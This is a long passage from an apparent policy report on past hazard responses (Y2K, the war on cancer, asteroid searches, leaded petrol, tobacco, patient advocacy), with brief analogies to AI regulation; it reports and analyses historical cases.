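Agreement that a hazard is real was neither necessary nor sufficient for action in these cases. Biologists accepted binding rules without it, and West Germany acted on forest damage that scientists had not established, while the United States waited ten years after scientists had agreed on the basic facts of acid rain. The strongest reason to seek agreement is that it helps people choose the right measure, and agreement about causes helps most with this. In the 1970s American power companies met new local air standards partly by building more than 400 tall chimneys. The air nearby improved, but the sulphur travelled further and came down as acid rain. By 1990 legislators knew they had to reduce the sulphur itself, and doing so worked even though they were mistaken about the main benefit.

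The 1976 rules on recombinant DNA were less well targeted, because they guarded against a danger that turned out to be very small. NIH could correct this because it had written the rules itself and could revise them as evidence arrived. Such precautions are an option when experts disagree about the size of a danger, as they do about AI, but biologists accepted them in 1975 partly because they cost little.

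## Does a surge of money help when no fix exists?

When Congress limited sulphur dioxide emissions in 1990, power companies could already buy low-sulphur coal or fit equipment to clean their chimney gases. Many hazards attract public attention before anyone has a remedy, and governments then pay for research in the hope of finding one. Scientists developed COVID-19 vaccines in less than a year, but they have been looking for an HIV vaccine since the 1980s and still don't have an effective one.

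### Three rules for a technological fix

In 2008 Daniel Sarewitz and the economist Richard Nelson proposed three rules for judging which social problems research can solve fairly quickly. Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* describes them:

1. The technology must largely embody the cause and effect that connect the problem to its solution.
2. People must be able to judge its effects by fairly unambiguous criteria.
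3. The research must improve a standardised technical core that already exists, meaning a version that works, however crudely.

Sarewitz and Nelson contrast vaccination with teaching children to read. A vaccine contains nearly everything it needs to work, so it protects people even in a badly run health system. Doctors, schools and insurers can agree to use it because they can see that it prevents disease. Researchers have also had a working vaccine to improve for more than two centuries, because the first one came from practical experience and folk knowledge rather than theory.

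How well reading lessons work depends on the teacher, the child and the school. Sarewitz and Nelson say that no teaching method has won lasting acceptance, and that no compelling evidence shows that results have improved, even over a century. That is probably too bleak, since a US government panel concluded in 2000 that systematic teaching of letter sounds helps children learn to read. But a school that adopts this method still has to train its teachers, and the results vary much more than those of a vaccine.

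Research on a problem that fails the rules may still be worth paying for. Sarewitz and Nelson advise describing it as long-term exploration with a significant chance of failure, and not promising a solution soon.

Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz argue in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules* that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for progress. Alessandro Volta, for example, invented the electric battery with no theory to guide him and no earlier version to improve. But a government can't plan a programme around lucky discoveries like this.

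People can also disagree about how to apply the rules. Hill notes in *Three rules for technological fixes* that Sarewitz and Nelson themselves concluded that climate research should focus on capturing carbon dioxide from the air rather than low-emission energy. Since then, solar power has become much cheaper, while air capture still removes a trivial share of emissions. Their choice made some sense under the first rule, because air capture removes the gas directly, while a solar panel helps only if someone burns less fuel. But solar cells had a working technical core in 2008, and engineers could easily measure their cost.

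### The year 2000 computer bug

Early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. The fault, known as Y2K, caused trouble well before then. In 1992 a 104-year-old American, Mary Bandar, was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because her birth year was recorded as "88". In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at one of its plants forward to 31 December 1999, and the security system stopped letting anyone in or out. Thomas (2017) gives both examples in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, a defence of the repair effort, which he helped to lead as a consultant.

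Y2K satisfied all three rules before most of the money arrived. Programmers knew the cause and how to fix it. They searched for code that handled dates and either changed the years to four digits or had the program treat low two-digit years as falling in the 2000s. They could then set the clock forward to check that the program worked. The work was tedious but required no new discovery, and nobody could postpone the deadline.

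The US Commerce Department estimated that American government and business spent about $100 billion on the Year 2000 computer problem, though one consultancy's estimate was as high as $225 billion. Worldwide estimates ranged from about $200 billion to $500 billion. After the date change, some Medicare payments were late and a spy satellite system worked less well for a time, but there was no serious disruption. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem concluded in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that the spending had been necessary.

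The economist John Quiggin thinks most Y2K spending was wasted. In *The Y2K scare* (2004), he points out that Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999 and that the country repaired only critical systems. Eastern European countries did almost nothing, and many small businesses waited to see what broke. All of them fared about as well as the United States and Australia. Quiggin would have repaired the few systems that could not be allowed to fail and fixed the others if they went wrong.

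The low-spending countries had fewer computers, but that explains only part of the difference in spending. The UN-sponsored International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) adjusted each country's spending for its number of automated systems and still found a range from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria.

A better reply is that countries that started late on the millennium bug benefited from other people's work. In 1996, repairing a line of business code cost $1 to $2, and experts expected the cost to pass $4 by 1998, but automated tools reduced it to a few pennies. Software companies also sent their repairs to customers everywhere, which protected people who had not prepared, according to *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* in The Conversation. Quiggin responds that Australia should then have waited, as Italy did. He may be right about Australia, but if every country had waited, nobody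 would have developed the tools.

Some failures also went unreported, though a failure that an organisation can hide is seldom a disaster. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* reports that Robert Bennett, the Senate committee's chairman, said people abroad were embarrassed about their problems and kept quiet. Official reports from 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, listed no incidents even though reliable news services had found some.

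Quiggin's strongest evidence comes from 1999. The consultancy Gartner expected 35 per cent of failures to occur that year, as computers began to handle dates in 2000, and only 10 per cent on 1 January itself. Yet no critical system failed in 1999, even though some organisations had prepared badly. Forecasters had also expected 2 to 3 per cent of the chips inside machines to fail, but by the last quarter of 1999 tests pointed to a failure rate of 0.001 per cent. By then, organisations had good reason to stop checking everything.

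Few managers had an incentive to stop spending. A manager who waited would be blamed for any failure and might be sued, while one who spent too much could say the programme had worked. Suppliers gained too. Thomas defends the effort but recalls that some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock.

Some of the unnecessary repairs were still useful, because many organisations replaced old computers with better ones. *Value Implications of Investments in Information Technology* reports that large American firms in the Fortune 1000 tended to gain value as they spent more on Y2K. Well-run firms may have spent more, so this doesn't prove that the spending caused the gain.

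Y2K repairs to banking, payroll and other essential systems were probably worth the money, while checks on microwave ovens were not. Nobody knows how the total spending divides between the two. Quiggin wrote in *Y2K*, 25 years after the event, that almost no serious research had compared the costs and benefits. Sarewitz and Nelson's rules correctly imply that the repairs would work, but they don't account for the size of a hazard, so a programme can satisfy them and still cost more than the harm it prevents.

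### The war on cancer

In December 1969 campaigners published a newspaper advertisement telling President Nixon that he could cure cancer and proposing to do it by 1976, the country's 200th birthday. Nixon called for the kind of effort that had split the atom and put a man on the moon, and in December 1971 he signed the National Cancer Act, which authorised about $1.6 billion over three years. The budget of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) more than tripled between 1971 and 1976. By 2009 the institute had spent about $105 billion, according to Gina Kolata of the *New York Times*, and its budget has since grown to around $7 billion a year.

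The comparison with the moon landing was misleading because engineers in 1961 understood the physics of rockets and had working ones to improve. In 1971, scientists did not know what made a normal cell cancerous, and they had no treatment to build on for most cancers that had spread. Cancer is also many diseases. Yaqub (2015), in *Explaining Variation in Medical Innovation*, mentions 137 types of blood cancer alone.

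The US cancer death rate did not fall for twenty years. John Bailar and Heather Gornik calculated in 1997 that, adjusted for the ageing of the population, it was 6 per cent higher in 1994 than in 1970. The rate peaked in 1991 and had fallen 34 per cent by 2022, according to the American Cancer Society.

In 2024, Katrina Goddard and colleagues at NCI estimated how much prevention, screening and treatment had each contributed to averting deaths from five common cancers between 1975 and 2020. They used models to compare actual deaths with those that would have occurred without these advances.

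| Cancer | Deaths averted | Share due to prevention or screening |
|---|---|---|
| Lung | 3.45 million | 98% |
| Breast | 1.03 million | 25% |
| Colorectal | 940,000 | 79% |
| Prostate | 360,000 | 56% |
| Cervical | 160,000 | Nearly 100% |

Prevention and screening account for 80 per cent of the 5.94 million deaths averted, mostly because people smoked less. For the four cancers other than lung cancer, screening averted about 1.4 million deaths and better treatment about 1.1 million. The study leaves out childhood leukaemia and other cancers for which treatment accounts for most of the fall in deaths, so it probably understates treatment's share of the overall decline. The benefit of prostate screening is disputed.

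The decline in smoking doesn't fit the idea of a technological fix. Scientists had linked smoking to lung cancer by the 1950s, and the Surgeon General publicised the evidence in 1964. The remedy was to persuade people to quit, or to tax and restrict smoking, and the results took decades. A problem can therefore fail Sarewitz and Nelson's rules and still have a slow fix available. A government that looks only for a new technology may spend too little on that kind of fix.

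Even the measure of success caused confusion. Doctors often report the share of patients alive five years after diagnosis, which earlier diagnosis can raise without extending anyone's life. Suppose a man will die of cancer at 70 whatever doctors do. If they find the tumour at 67, he counts as a death within five years, but if screening finds it at 63, he counts as a survivor. The death rate avoids this problem, but it responds slowly and reflects prevention as well as treatment.

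Cancer treatment improved earliest where doctors already had drugs that had some effect. By the late 1940s, drugs could produce temporary remissions in childhood leukaemia, and doctors spent the following decades testing new combinations and doses. In the early 1960s, fewer than one in ten children with the disease survived for five years, compared with about nine in ten now. Progress against many adult cancers took much longer.

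Patients with advanced melanoma, a skin cancer, once typically lived for less than a year, but in a large trial of two drugs that help the immune system attack tumours, half were still alive after about six years. Those drugs depended on decades of basic research, so *Saving Science* (Sarewitz, 2016) was too pessimistic when it listed metastatic cancer, which has spread from its original site, among the problems where science has produced confusion instead of solutions.

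The war on cancer missed its own deadline, but the research may have been worth the cost. Suppose that NCI has spent $200 billion in total, which is probably too high, and that the only benefit was the 1.2 million deaths that treatment averted in Goddard's study. The research would then have cost about $170,000 per death averted. That figure excludes what patients and insurers paid for treatment and what companies spent developing drugs. Even a cost several times higher would compare well with that of the toxin controls in Tengs's study.

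### Searching for asteroids

Asteroids are known to have killed almost nobody, and no industry defends them. In 2013 an object about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured around 1,500 people, mostly through broken glass, but killed nobody. Public interest had already grown after fragments of a comet struck Jupiter in 1994 and left dark marks as large as the Earth.

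In 1998 NASA accepted a goal of finding 90 per cent of the near-Earth objects more than a kilometre wide within ten years. The impact of an object that size could damage farming across the world. Astronomers reached the goal around 2010, two or three years late, and have now found more than 95 per cent. The search cost only about $4 million a year.

In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects wider than 140 metres by the end of 2020. Astronomers had found only about 40 per cent by then, and have still found less than half. An object 140 metres wide reflects about a fiftieth as much light as an equally reflective one a kilometre wide, and there are roughly 25 times as many objects wider than 140 metres as there are wider than a kilometre. NASA told Congress in 2007 that it could not afford a new programme to meet the goal, and Congress did not fund one.

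Both searches satisfied the three rules. Astronomers had working telescopes and could measure their progress. If 90 of every 100 large asteroids that a telescope spots are already in the catalogue, the catalogue is probably about 90 per cent complete, allowing for objects that are unusually hard to see. Finding an asteroid does not stop it, but with decades of warning, a small push would be enough to make it miss Earth. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour.

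The search lacked money. NASA spent about $4 million on it in 2009 and $40 million in 2014, after Chelyabinsk. By the mid-2020s its annual budget for planetary defence was over $200 million, most of it for NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope that should find dark asteroids more easily. The telescope's designers had spent more than a decade competing for funds against missions with greater scientific appeal. NASA has planned to launch it in 2027 and would then need about another decade to reach the 2005 goal. A cheap search needed only a working remedy and a lack of opponents, but a more expensive one also needed someone to keep pressing for it.

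NASA's missed goal for finding smaller asteroids matters less than the goal it met for large ones. If a one-kilometre asteroid strikes every 500,000 years and kills a billion people, it causes an average of 2,000 deaths a year. The search for large asteroids cost about $50 million, which was cheap given that risk, even if many attempts at deflection would fail. Smaller asteroids strike more often but would usually devastate a region rather than the world, and finding them costs far more.

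### Can money create a fix?

Supporters of a research surge can reply that every technical core was once missing and somebody had to pay to create it. CFC producers developed substitutes for ozone-destroying gases after public concern gave them a reason to look for some. Pielke's *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix* cites the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who coined the phrase "technological fix" and used the atomic bomb as an example of how much easier engineering can be than social change. But the bomb's designers started from a known physical process and could tell at once whether a test had succeeded.

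The COVID-19 vaccines also had a head start. The US government paid for research, trials and factories, and guaranteed to buy the vaccines. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Vaccine Exception* argues that this worked because vaccines draw on 200 years of practice and have an unusually clear measure of success. The Institute for Progress adds that researchers had made many of the core discoveries behind the mRNA vaccines years earlier, mostly while working on other diseases. The surge of money greatly sped up the last stages.

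HIV is a better test, because drug research was much more successful than vaccine research against the same virus. According to Yaqub, vaccine research received almost $1 billion a year. One trial stopped in 2007 after more people became infected in the vaccinated group than in the placebo group. Another, with about 16,000 participants, cost $119 million and found only limited, short-lived protection. By the late 1990s, however, combinations of drugs could keep the virus at very low levels.

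Yaqub attributes much of the difference to testing. Early HIV drugs were toxic, but dying patients were willing to try them, and doctors could learn from the results. A vaccine goes to healthy people, who will not accept such risks. A vaccine made from weakened HIV might regain the virus's full strength or cause AIDS decades later, so researchers mostly used fragments of the virus, which are safer but less likely to work. They also could not use animals to identify promising vaccines, because no animal's response to HIV was similar enough to a human's.

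Yaqub then sorted 34 diseases by whether researchers could safely study them in people and whether they had good animal models. Ten diseases, including AIDS, malaria and tuberculosis, met neither condition and had no vaccine or only poor ones. Most of the others had a vaccine. Measles had no good animal model, but it was usually mild enough to study in people. Rabies was too deadly for that, but researchers could study it in animals. Yaqub knew which vaccines existed when he classified the diseases, which may have influenced some of his choices. There are also exceptions to the pattern, such as syphilis, which has an animal model but no vaccine.

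If Yaqub is right, money can help produce a fix when researchers can try many versions, learn quickly from failures and make mistakes without disastrous results. Alignment is also hard to test safely, because some failures could be too dangerous to allow. A programme without these conditions should explore several remedies at once. There is still no HIV vaccine, for example, but people at risk can now protect themselves with drugs, including an injection every six months that prevented nearly all infections in trials.

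Money can also improve the tests themselves. In 1935 two American teams gave experimental polio vaccines to thousands of children. Neither proved effective, and at least one probably gave some children polio. In 1949 John Enders and his colleagues, with a grant from a polio charity, learned to grow the virus in human tissue other than nerve tissue. This made the virus much easier to produce and study, and six years later Jonas Salk had a vaccine that worked.

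## How do industries and campaigners shape the response?

No company profits from asteroids, so nobody opposed the search for them. But most hazards come from something people make and sell, and a remedy usually costs the makers money. In the late 1970s the political scientist James Q. Wilson sent his students to see how American regulatory agencies worked in practice. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he wanted to test the theory of "capture", which holds that industries end up controlling the agencies that regulate them. Wilson sorted policies into four categories, by whether a few parties or many bear the costs and whether a few or many receive the benefits. The table gives a hazard for each category.

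| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| Costs fall on a few | Workplace accidents: workers gain, employers pay ("interest group politics") | Leaded petrol: children everywhere gain, a few manufacturers lose ("entrepreneurial politics") |
| Costs fall on many | A rare disease: patients gain, taxpayers pay ("client politics") | Asteroids: everyone gains a little and pays a little ("majoritarian politics") |

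The public is at the greatest disadvantage when a rule would benefit everyone but its costs would fall on a few firms. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule is worth $10 a year to each of 100 million people and costs each of five firms $100 million a year. The benefits are twice the costs. But someone who spends an evening writing to a senator gives up more than $10 worth of time, hardly changes the outcome, and gets the $10 anyway if other people do the work. Each firm can justify spending millions on lobbyists.

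Yet the American public has won many fights of this kind, especially over pollution. Melnick gives several reasons in *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* (1998). Many people donate to environmental groups because they believe in the cause, and foundations paid for some of the groups' first lawyers. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader showed that a campaigner can influence Congress without organising the public. He labelled votes in Congress as for or against consumers, and legislators feared that an opponent would use the label at the next election. Politicians also competed for credit. In 1970 President Nixon and Senator Edmund Muskie, a likely challenger, tried to outdo each other on clean air, and Congress passed a law that required new cars to emit 90 per cent less pollution.

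Wilson's categories are less fixed than the table suggests. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a Princeton textbook chapter, argues that politics helps decide who pays, and focuses instead on which side is organised. People with rare diseases have a great deal at stake, but few belonged to effective groups until politicians such as Representative Henry Waxman helped them organise. Congress then subsidised drugs for them. The chapter also says that opponents of a rule can respond to a shocking event by asking for more study, because the public soon loses interest. In 1926 a government committee asked for further study of leaded petrol, but independent researchers did not get substantial public money for it until about 1970.

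### Fifty years of leaded petrol

Fuel that ignites too early makes an engine knock and lose power. In the early 1920s Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors (GM) who later invented CFCs, found that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol prevented this. Alcohol worked too, and Midgley had demonstrated a car that ran on a 30 per cent blend. But *Applying Cost-Benefit to Past Decisions* (Ackerman, Heinzerling and Massey, 2005) points out that GM could not patent alcohol. Alcohol was also expensive, and it would have replaced a large share of the petrol in every tank, whereas about three cubic centimetres of the lead additive treated a whole gallon. In 1924 GM, DuPont and Standard Oil set up the Ethyl Corporation to make the additive, and kept the word "lead" out of the company's name and advertising.

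Doctors had known for centuries that lead damages the brain. In 1922 a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would collect in busy streets. The Surgeon General asked GM about this, and Midgley replied that the company had given it "very serious consideration" but had no experimental data. Needleman and Gee recount this exchange and much of what followed in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. Needleman was not a neutral historian, because his research later helped to condemn leaded petrol, but the main events are well documented.

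In October 1924, workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate. Five died within about a week, and 35 others had severe symptoms. A company spokesman told reporters that nothing ought to be said about the matter "in the public interest", according to The Conversation's *A century of tragedy*. The day after the fifth death, the federal Bureau of Mines published animal tests that showed no danger to the public. GM had paid for the tests, and Ethyl had the right to approve drafts of the report.

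The Surgeon General called a conference on leaded petrol in May 1925. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that almost everyone would be using the fuel before the public noticed. He and others wanted the companies to prove their product was safe. The companies replied that nobody had shown any harm to the public, and an Ethyl executive called the lead additive an "apparent gift of God". The meeting ended after less than seven hours, and Ethyl suspended sales while a committee investigated.

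The committee had seven months and examined 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. It found no good grounds for banning leaded petrol, but warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and urged the government to keep studying the question. The government did not do so, and Ethyl and GM paid for all the research on the additive for the next forty years. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop calling leaded petrol dangerous.

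Most of the reassurance came from Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory the companies had founded. Kehoe found lead in factory workers who did not handle the additive, and later in farmers outside Mexico City. He concluded that lead in the body was natural and that low levels were harmless. Nobody seriously challenged this until 1965. That year Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had learned to keep stray lead out of his samples while measuring the age of the Earth, published evidence that modern people carried hundreds of times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. Kehoe's farmers were contaminated as well. Patterson said that men from Ethyl offered him research money in return for favourable results. He refused, and soon lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

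### What broke the deadlock

GM had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962. In 1970 it announced that it would meet the limits in the new Clean Air Act by fitting new cars with catalytic converters, which use platinum to clean exhaust gases. Lead ruins the platinum, so GM, which had helped to create leaded petrol, now needed unleaded petrol. EPA required filling stations to sell it.

If EPA had relied on catalytic converters alone, lead would have disappeared only as fast as old cars did, and someone might have invented a converter that tolerated it. EPA therefore also drafted a rule to protect health by reducing the lead in ordinary petrol. It gave much of the work to two recent graduates, who describe it in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (Bridbord and Hanson, 2009). They think they got the job partly because their superiors expected them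 to fail. A lobbyist offered David Hanson a better-paid post. The federal health department opposed the rule, and many experts worried that it would draw money away from dealing with lead paint in old houses. During the 1973 oil embargo, an industry advertisement claimed that removing lead would waste a million barrels of oil a day, but EPA estimated 30,000.

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, asked a court to make EPA decide, and the court gave the agency 30 days. EPA issued the rule in December 1973. Ethyl and other companies sued, and a panel of judges struck the rule down in January 1975. The full appeals court restored it in 1976, ruling that the law allowed EPA to act before anyone had proved harm. Industry had warned that the rule could threaten as many as 50 refineries, but Kenneth Bridbord and Hanson know of only one that supposedly closed because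 of it.

The health rule required refiners to reduce lead to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon across all the petrol they made, so a refiner that sold equal amounts of leaded and unleaded petrol could still put 1 gram in each leaded gallon. The rule became easier to meet as more people drove cars with catalytic converters, which need unleaded petrol, so its effect is hard to separate from theirs. Between 1976 and 1980 the amount of lead used in petrol fell by half, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 per cent.

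In 1981 the Reagan administration announced a review that was widely expected to loosen the limits on lead in petrol. Many refiners had fought such limits since the 1920s. But according to Loeb's *Leading the Charge*, those that had already paid for equipment to make unleaded petrol did not want their rivals to escape the same expense, and the public firmly opposed deregulation. In 1982 the EPA tightened the rules instead. It let small refiners buy lead rights from companies that did not need them, which made the tighter limits easier to accept.

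EPA (1985) ordered a further 90 per cent cut in the lead content of leaded petrol from 1986. One reason was that 16 per cent of the vehicles that needed unleaded petrol were running on leaded, which was cheaper. EPA's *Prohibition on Gasoline Containing Lead or Lead Additives* banned the sale of leaded petrol for road vehicles from January 1996.

Needleman and Gee cite an estimate that lower blood lead is worth $100 billion to $300 billion for the children born in a single year, though some of the drop came from less lead in food cans and paint. By that measure the effort was extremely useful, but nobody could have shown this in 1973. Ackerman and colleagues point out that the cost-benefit study behind the 1985 decision, which economists often praise, depended on blood measurements that the earlier rule had made possible. If EPA had needed such a study before acting at all, it might have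 waited much longer.

Other countries' experience shows more clearly how the catalytic converter affected the removal of lead from petrol. West Germany cut the maximum lead content of petrol by three-quarters between 1972 and 1976 on scientific advice, without converters or much public pressure, but did not introduce unleaded petrol until 1984. In Britain, a campaign called CLEAR, supported by a millionaire, helped persuade the government to seek lead-free petrol in 1983, just before an election. The European Commission was unenthusiastic until West Germany, worried about its dying forests, decided that cars needed converters. New Zealand's official Toxic Substances Board recommended removing lead in 1981, but leaded petrol stayed on sale until 1996. Wilson and Horrocks (2008), in *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline*, blame the delay on lobbying by the additive's supplier and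 on officials who kept asking for local proof of harm. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021.

Evidence about health was therefore enough to reduce lead, but lead was usually removed completely only where car makers needed unleaded fuel. In the United States, this need also broke the deadlock by dividing the industry. Some of the best evidence of harm came later, including Needleman's study linking lead in children's teeth to lower intelligence, which appeared in 1979, nine years after GM's announcement. The public contributed indirectly, since GM needed catalytic converters only because of a law against smog.

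Leaded petrol stayed in use even though alcohol blends were on sale in about two dozen countries by 1925. Decades later, by Needleman's account, a DuPont employee told him over dinner that the company would not spend $100 million on finding a safer additive because its economists expected petrol sales to level off. Needleman was recalling a conversation held after a good deal of wine, but his account fits what DuPont did about CFCs, where it expected a market for the substitutes.

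### Tobacco and the business of doubt

Ethyl and GM controlled nearly all the research on their product, so they could just say it was safe. Cigarette companies had a harder task, because by the early 1950s independent scientists in several countries had linked smoking to lung cancer. In December 1953 the heads of the largest American companies met in New York and hired a public relations firm. The next month they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, promising to pay for research into the question. For decades they financed scientists, often to study other possible causes of cancer, and publicised anything that made the link look uncertain. A 1969 memo from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson contains the words "Doubt is our product". In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the major companies had conspired to defraud the public.

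This strategy can work even if no one believes that smoking is safe. If scientists still seem to be arguing, smokers have an excuse not to quit and legislators have an excuse to wait. The strategy also takes little effort, because real studies always have weaknesses that a critic can point out.

Honest scientists have doubts too, and the best evidence that a stated view is insincere is a gap between what someone says in public and in private. In 1925 Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official and paid consultant to Ethyl, wrote an unsigned editorial in a medical journal saying that leaded petrol was completely safe. In private, he wrote that he agreed with a colleague who thought lead had no business in the human body. Letters like this usually come to light decades later, often through lawsuits. An earlier sign is whether a company requires the scientists it pays to get its approval before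 publishing, as Ethyl did.

Regulators can also make their rules harder to attack. EPA staff thought Patterson was probably right about lead, but they left his work out of their case, mainly because they could not link his findings to specific amounts of lead in petrol. They also feared that the industry, which had worked hard to discredit his studies, might succeed in court. They relied instead on a wide range of other research, so that a successful attack on one study would not overturn the rule.

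### Why firms sometimes ask for rules

Bruce Yandle, an economist who reviewed regulations for the government in the 1970s, was surprised to meet industry representatives who feared he might get rid of expensive rules. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explained this as the result of an alliance, which Yandle named after two groups that support laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists support these laws for moral reasons, while bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they close their competitors for a day.

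A rule can increase a firm's profits even when it raises the firm's costs. Suppose a new standard raises the price of a product by $5. A firm whose cost per unit rises by $3 gains $2 on every sale, while one whose cost rises by $8 loses $3. Firms that have already complied, or can comply cheaply, therefore have a reason to want strict rules for everyone.

Companies may also support regulation for other reasons. A company that sells across the United States may prefer one national rule to fifty state ones. It may hope that following an official standard will protect it in court, or it may expect a rule anyway and support the mildest version. Some owners also worry about the harm. In the nineteenth century the Wedgwood pottery wanted the British government to extend factory law to the pottery industry. Needleman and Gee say Wedgwood was troubled by lead poisoning among its workers and by competition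 from less scrupulous employers. Other potters objected, and controls on lead did not arrive until 1867.

Outsiders can't observe a firm's motives directly, but the laws it supports are evidence of them, because each motive would lead it to want different laws. The same test applies to any industry, including AI.

| Possible motive | What the firm would want | What would count against this motive |
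|---|---|---|
| Advantage over rivals | Rules that cost competitors more, such as strict standards for new plants only | Supporting a rule that costs the firm more than its rivals |
| One standard | A national rule that overrides state laws | Accepting that states may go further |
| Protection from lawsuits | A legal defence for anyone who complies | Accepting the rule while remaining fully liable |
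| Concern about the hazard | A rule that works, with inspections and penalties | Lobbying in private to weaken the details |

The timing of a firm's support for regulation can also help reveal its motive. Refiners began to defend lead limits after they had bought the equipment to meet them, which suggests they wanted an advantage over rivals. Refusing to act before competitors do is weaker evidence of self-interest, because a firm that pays for safety alone may lose customers without reducing the hazard. An owner with real concerns may therefore still wait for a law.

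Business allies can make a rule worse. Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977 with the support of environmentalists and of eastern companies and miners who produced high-sulphur coal. New power plants then had to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from chimney gases, even if they burned low-sulphur western coal. This helped eastern coal producers by removing much of the advantage of cleaner coal. Melnick cites a study which found that obvious alternatives would have been better for both the economy and the environment.

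Those who profit from a rule did not necessarily cause it. Melnick argues that these "bootleggers" are usually junior partners, who seldom start a campaign and cannot keep a rule alive once its moral supporters lose interest. American CFC makers were late to support the ozone treaty, and Congress later taxed away their windfall. Wansley (2015) suggests that people who want rules in the public interest should sometimes deliberately recruit such allies to counter the firms that oppose those rules. The phase-out of leaded petrol supports this, although nobody had planned for GM to change sides.

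### Patients' groups and research money

Medical research is a good area for measuring what campaigners achieve, because there are many diseases and the government records how much it spends on each. In an article for the Hoover Institution, the economist Gary Becker complained that funding priority went to the diseases with the best-organised groups rather than the deadliest ones. The US government was then spending about $12 billion a year on medical research.

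In *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* (2012), the sociologist Rachel Kahn Best tested how patient advocacy groups influenced federal research funding for 53 diseases between 1989 and 2007. She combined federal research budgets with death rates, the tax records of disease charities and lists of people who testified to Congress. Diseases with strong organisations received millions of dollars more over the period than those with weak ones, according to Medical Xpress' *Patient-led advocacy has changed how US government funds medical research* (2012). The number of large charities doing such advocacy grew from about 400 in the early 1990s to more than 1,000 by 2003.

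Stigmatised diseases such as lung cancer and liver disease, which many people blame on the patients, attracted less advocacy. Most patients with pancreatic cancer die too soon after diagnosis to campaign. Best also found that politicians increasingly saw patients as the beneficiaries of research grants for their disease, so it mattered more whether those patients seemed to deserve help.

Some of the link between advocacy and funding may exist because funding encourages advocacy. A promising new line of research can also attract both grants and volunteers, and a charity may grow because its disease is already becoming prominent. Following the same diseases for 19 years reduces these problems but does not remove them.

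AIDS received more research money than any other disease, and it is the usual example of what patients can achieve by protesting. In *Whose deaths matter?*, Armstrong and colleagues (2006) tracked newspaper and television coverage of seven diseases over 19 years, and concluded that scholars had drawn the wrong lessons from AIDS about how other diseases win attention. Coverage depended on both how many people were ill and who they were. Journalists paid much less attention to diseases that disproportionately affect Black Americans. Diseases with more organisations working on them got more coverage, though this depended on the kind of organisation.

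AIDS was new, infectious and spreading, and it killed young adults. Many of the first American patients were gay men in large cities, where activists already had organisations, newspapers and experience of protest. This may be how AIDS escaped the neglect that stigmatised diseases usually suffer. People with lung cancer, by contrast, are mostly older, live all over the country, and had no common organisation before they fell ill.

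### Do campaigners distort priorities?

The AIDS campaigners' success provoked a reaction that partly answers Becker's complaint. Groups for other diseases protested that they received fewer "dollars per death", and politicians pressed NIH to match its spending more closely to death rates. Advocacy first shifted money towards well-organised patients and then, to some extent, towards the deadliest diseases. NIH officials disliked both kinds of pressure and preferred to judge proposals on scientific grounds. They had a point, because death counts leave out arthritis and most mental illness, and don't show whether researchers have a promising idea.

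The best evidence that campaigners add information comes from rare diseases. In *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?*, Hegde and Sampat studied lobbying for NIH money using data on 955 rare diseases, according to NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*. Diseases whose supporters lobbied were more likely to get "soft earmarks", passages in which Congress encourages NIH to study a disease without ordering it to. These passages were associated only with disease-specific grant programmes, which make up less than a third of NIH's grants. Groups lobbied more for diseases that did more harm, and lobbying was more likely to be accompanied by a change in funding when the science was promising.

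Deepak Hegde and Bhaven Sampat conclude that lobbying may give politicians useful information and does not necessarily distort research. This is a reasonable reading, but research may have escaped distortion because NIH officials resisted pressure to fund weak science. Research on rare diseases also costs little compared with research on cancer or AIDS, so a lobby for a rare disease can win funding without taking much from other diseases.

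One disease can gain funding without another losing it if the total budget grows. If a research budget doubles from $10 billion to $20 billion while the share going to a disease without campaigners falls from 2 per cent to 1.5 per cent, that disease's funding still rises from $200 million to $300 million. Best's study covers a period when NIH's budget was growing quickly, including a doubling between 1998 and 2003, so most diseases could gain at once. She noted that the budget had since levelled off and that competition might have become fiercer. Patients' groups had lobbied for the increase, but neither study measures how much of it they caused.

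Campaigners do shift money towards people who can organise, and stigma makes this unfair. But this distorts priorities only if they would be ranked better without campaigners. That may be the case at NIH, where scientists review the proposals. Without campaigners, however, the debate over leaded petrol would have relied on the industry for the research, the experts and most of the testimony. NRDC's 1973 lawsuit forced a decision that EPA might otherwise have put off, and nobody has identified a comparable programme that lost money as a result.

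AIDS patients could march on NIH, but when a hazard has not yet hurt anybody, its future victims do not know who they are and cannot join a group. Someone else has to campaign for them, usually with money from foundations or from people who care about the cause. Melnick admires what environmental groups have achieved this way, but he thinks that relying on such funding almost guarantees an apocalyptic message, because alarm keeps the donations coming.

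## How do the public and experts see catastrophic risk from AI?

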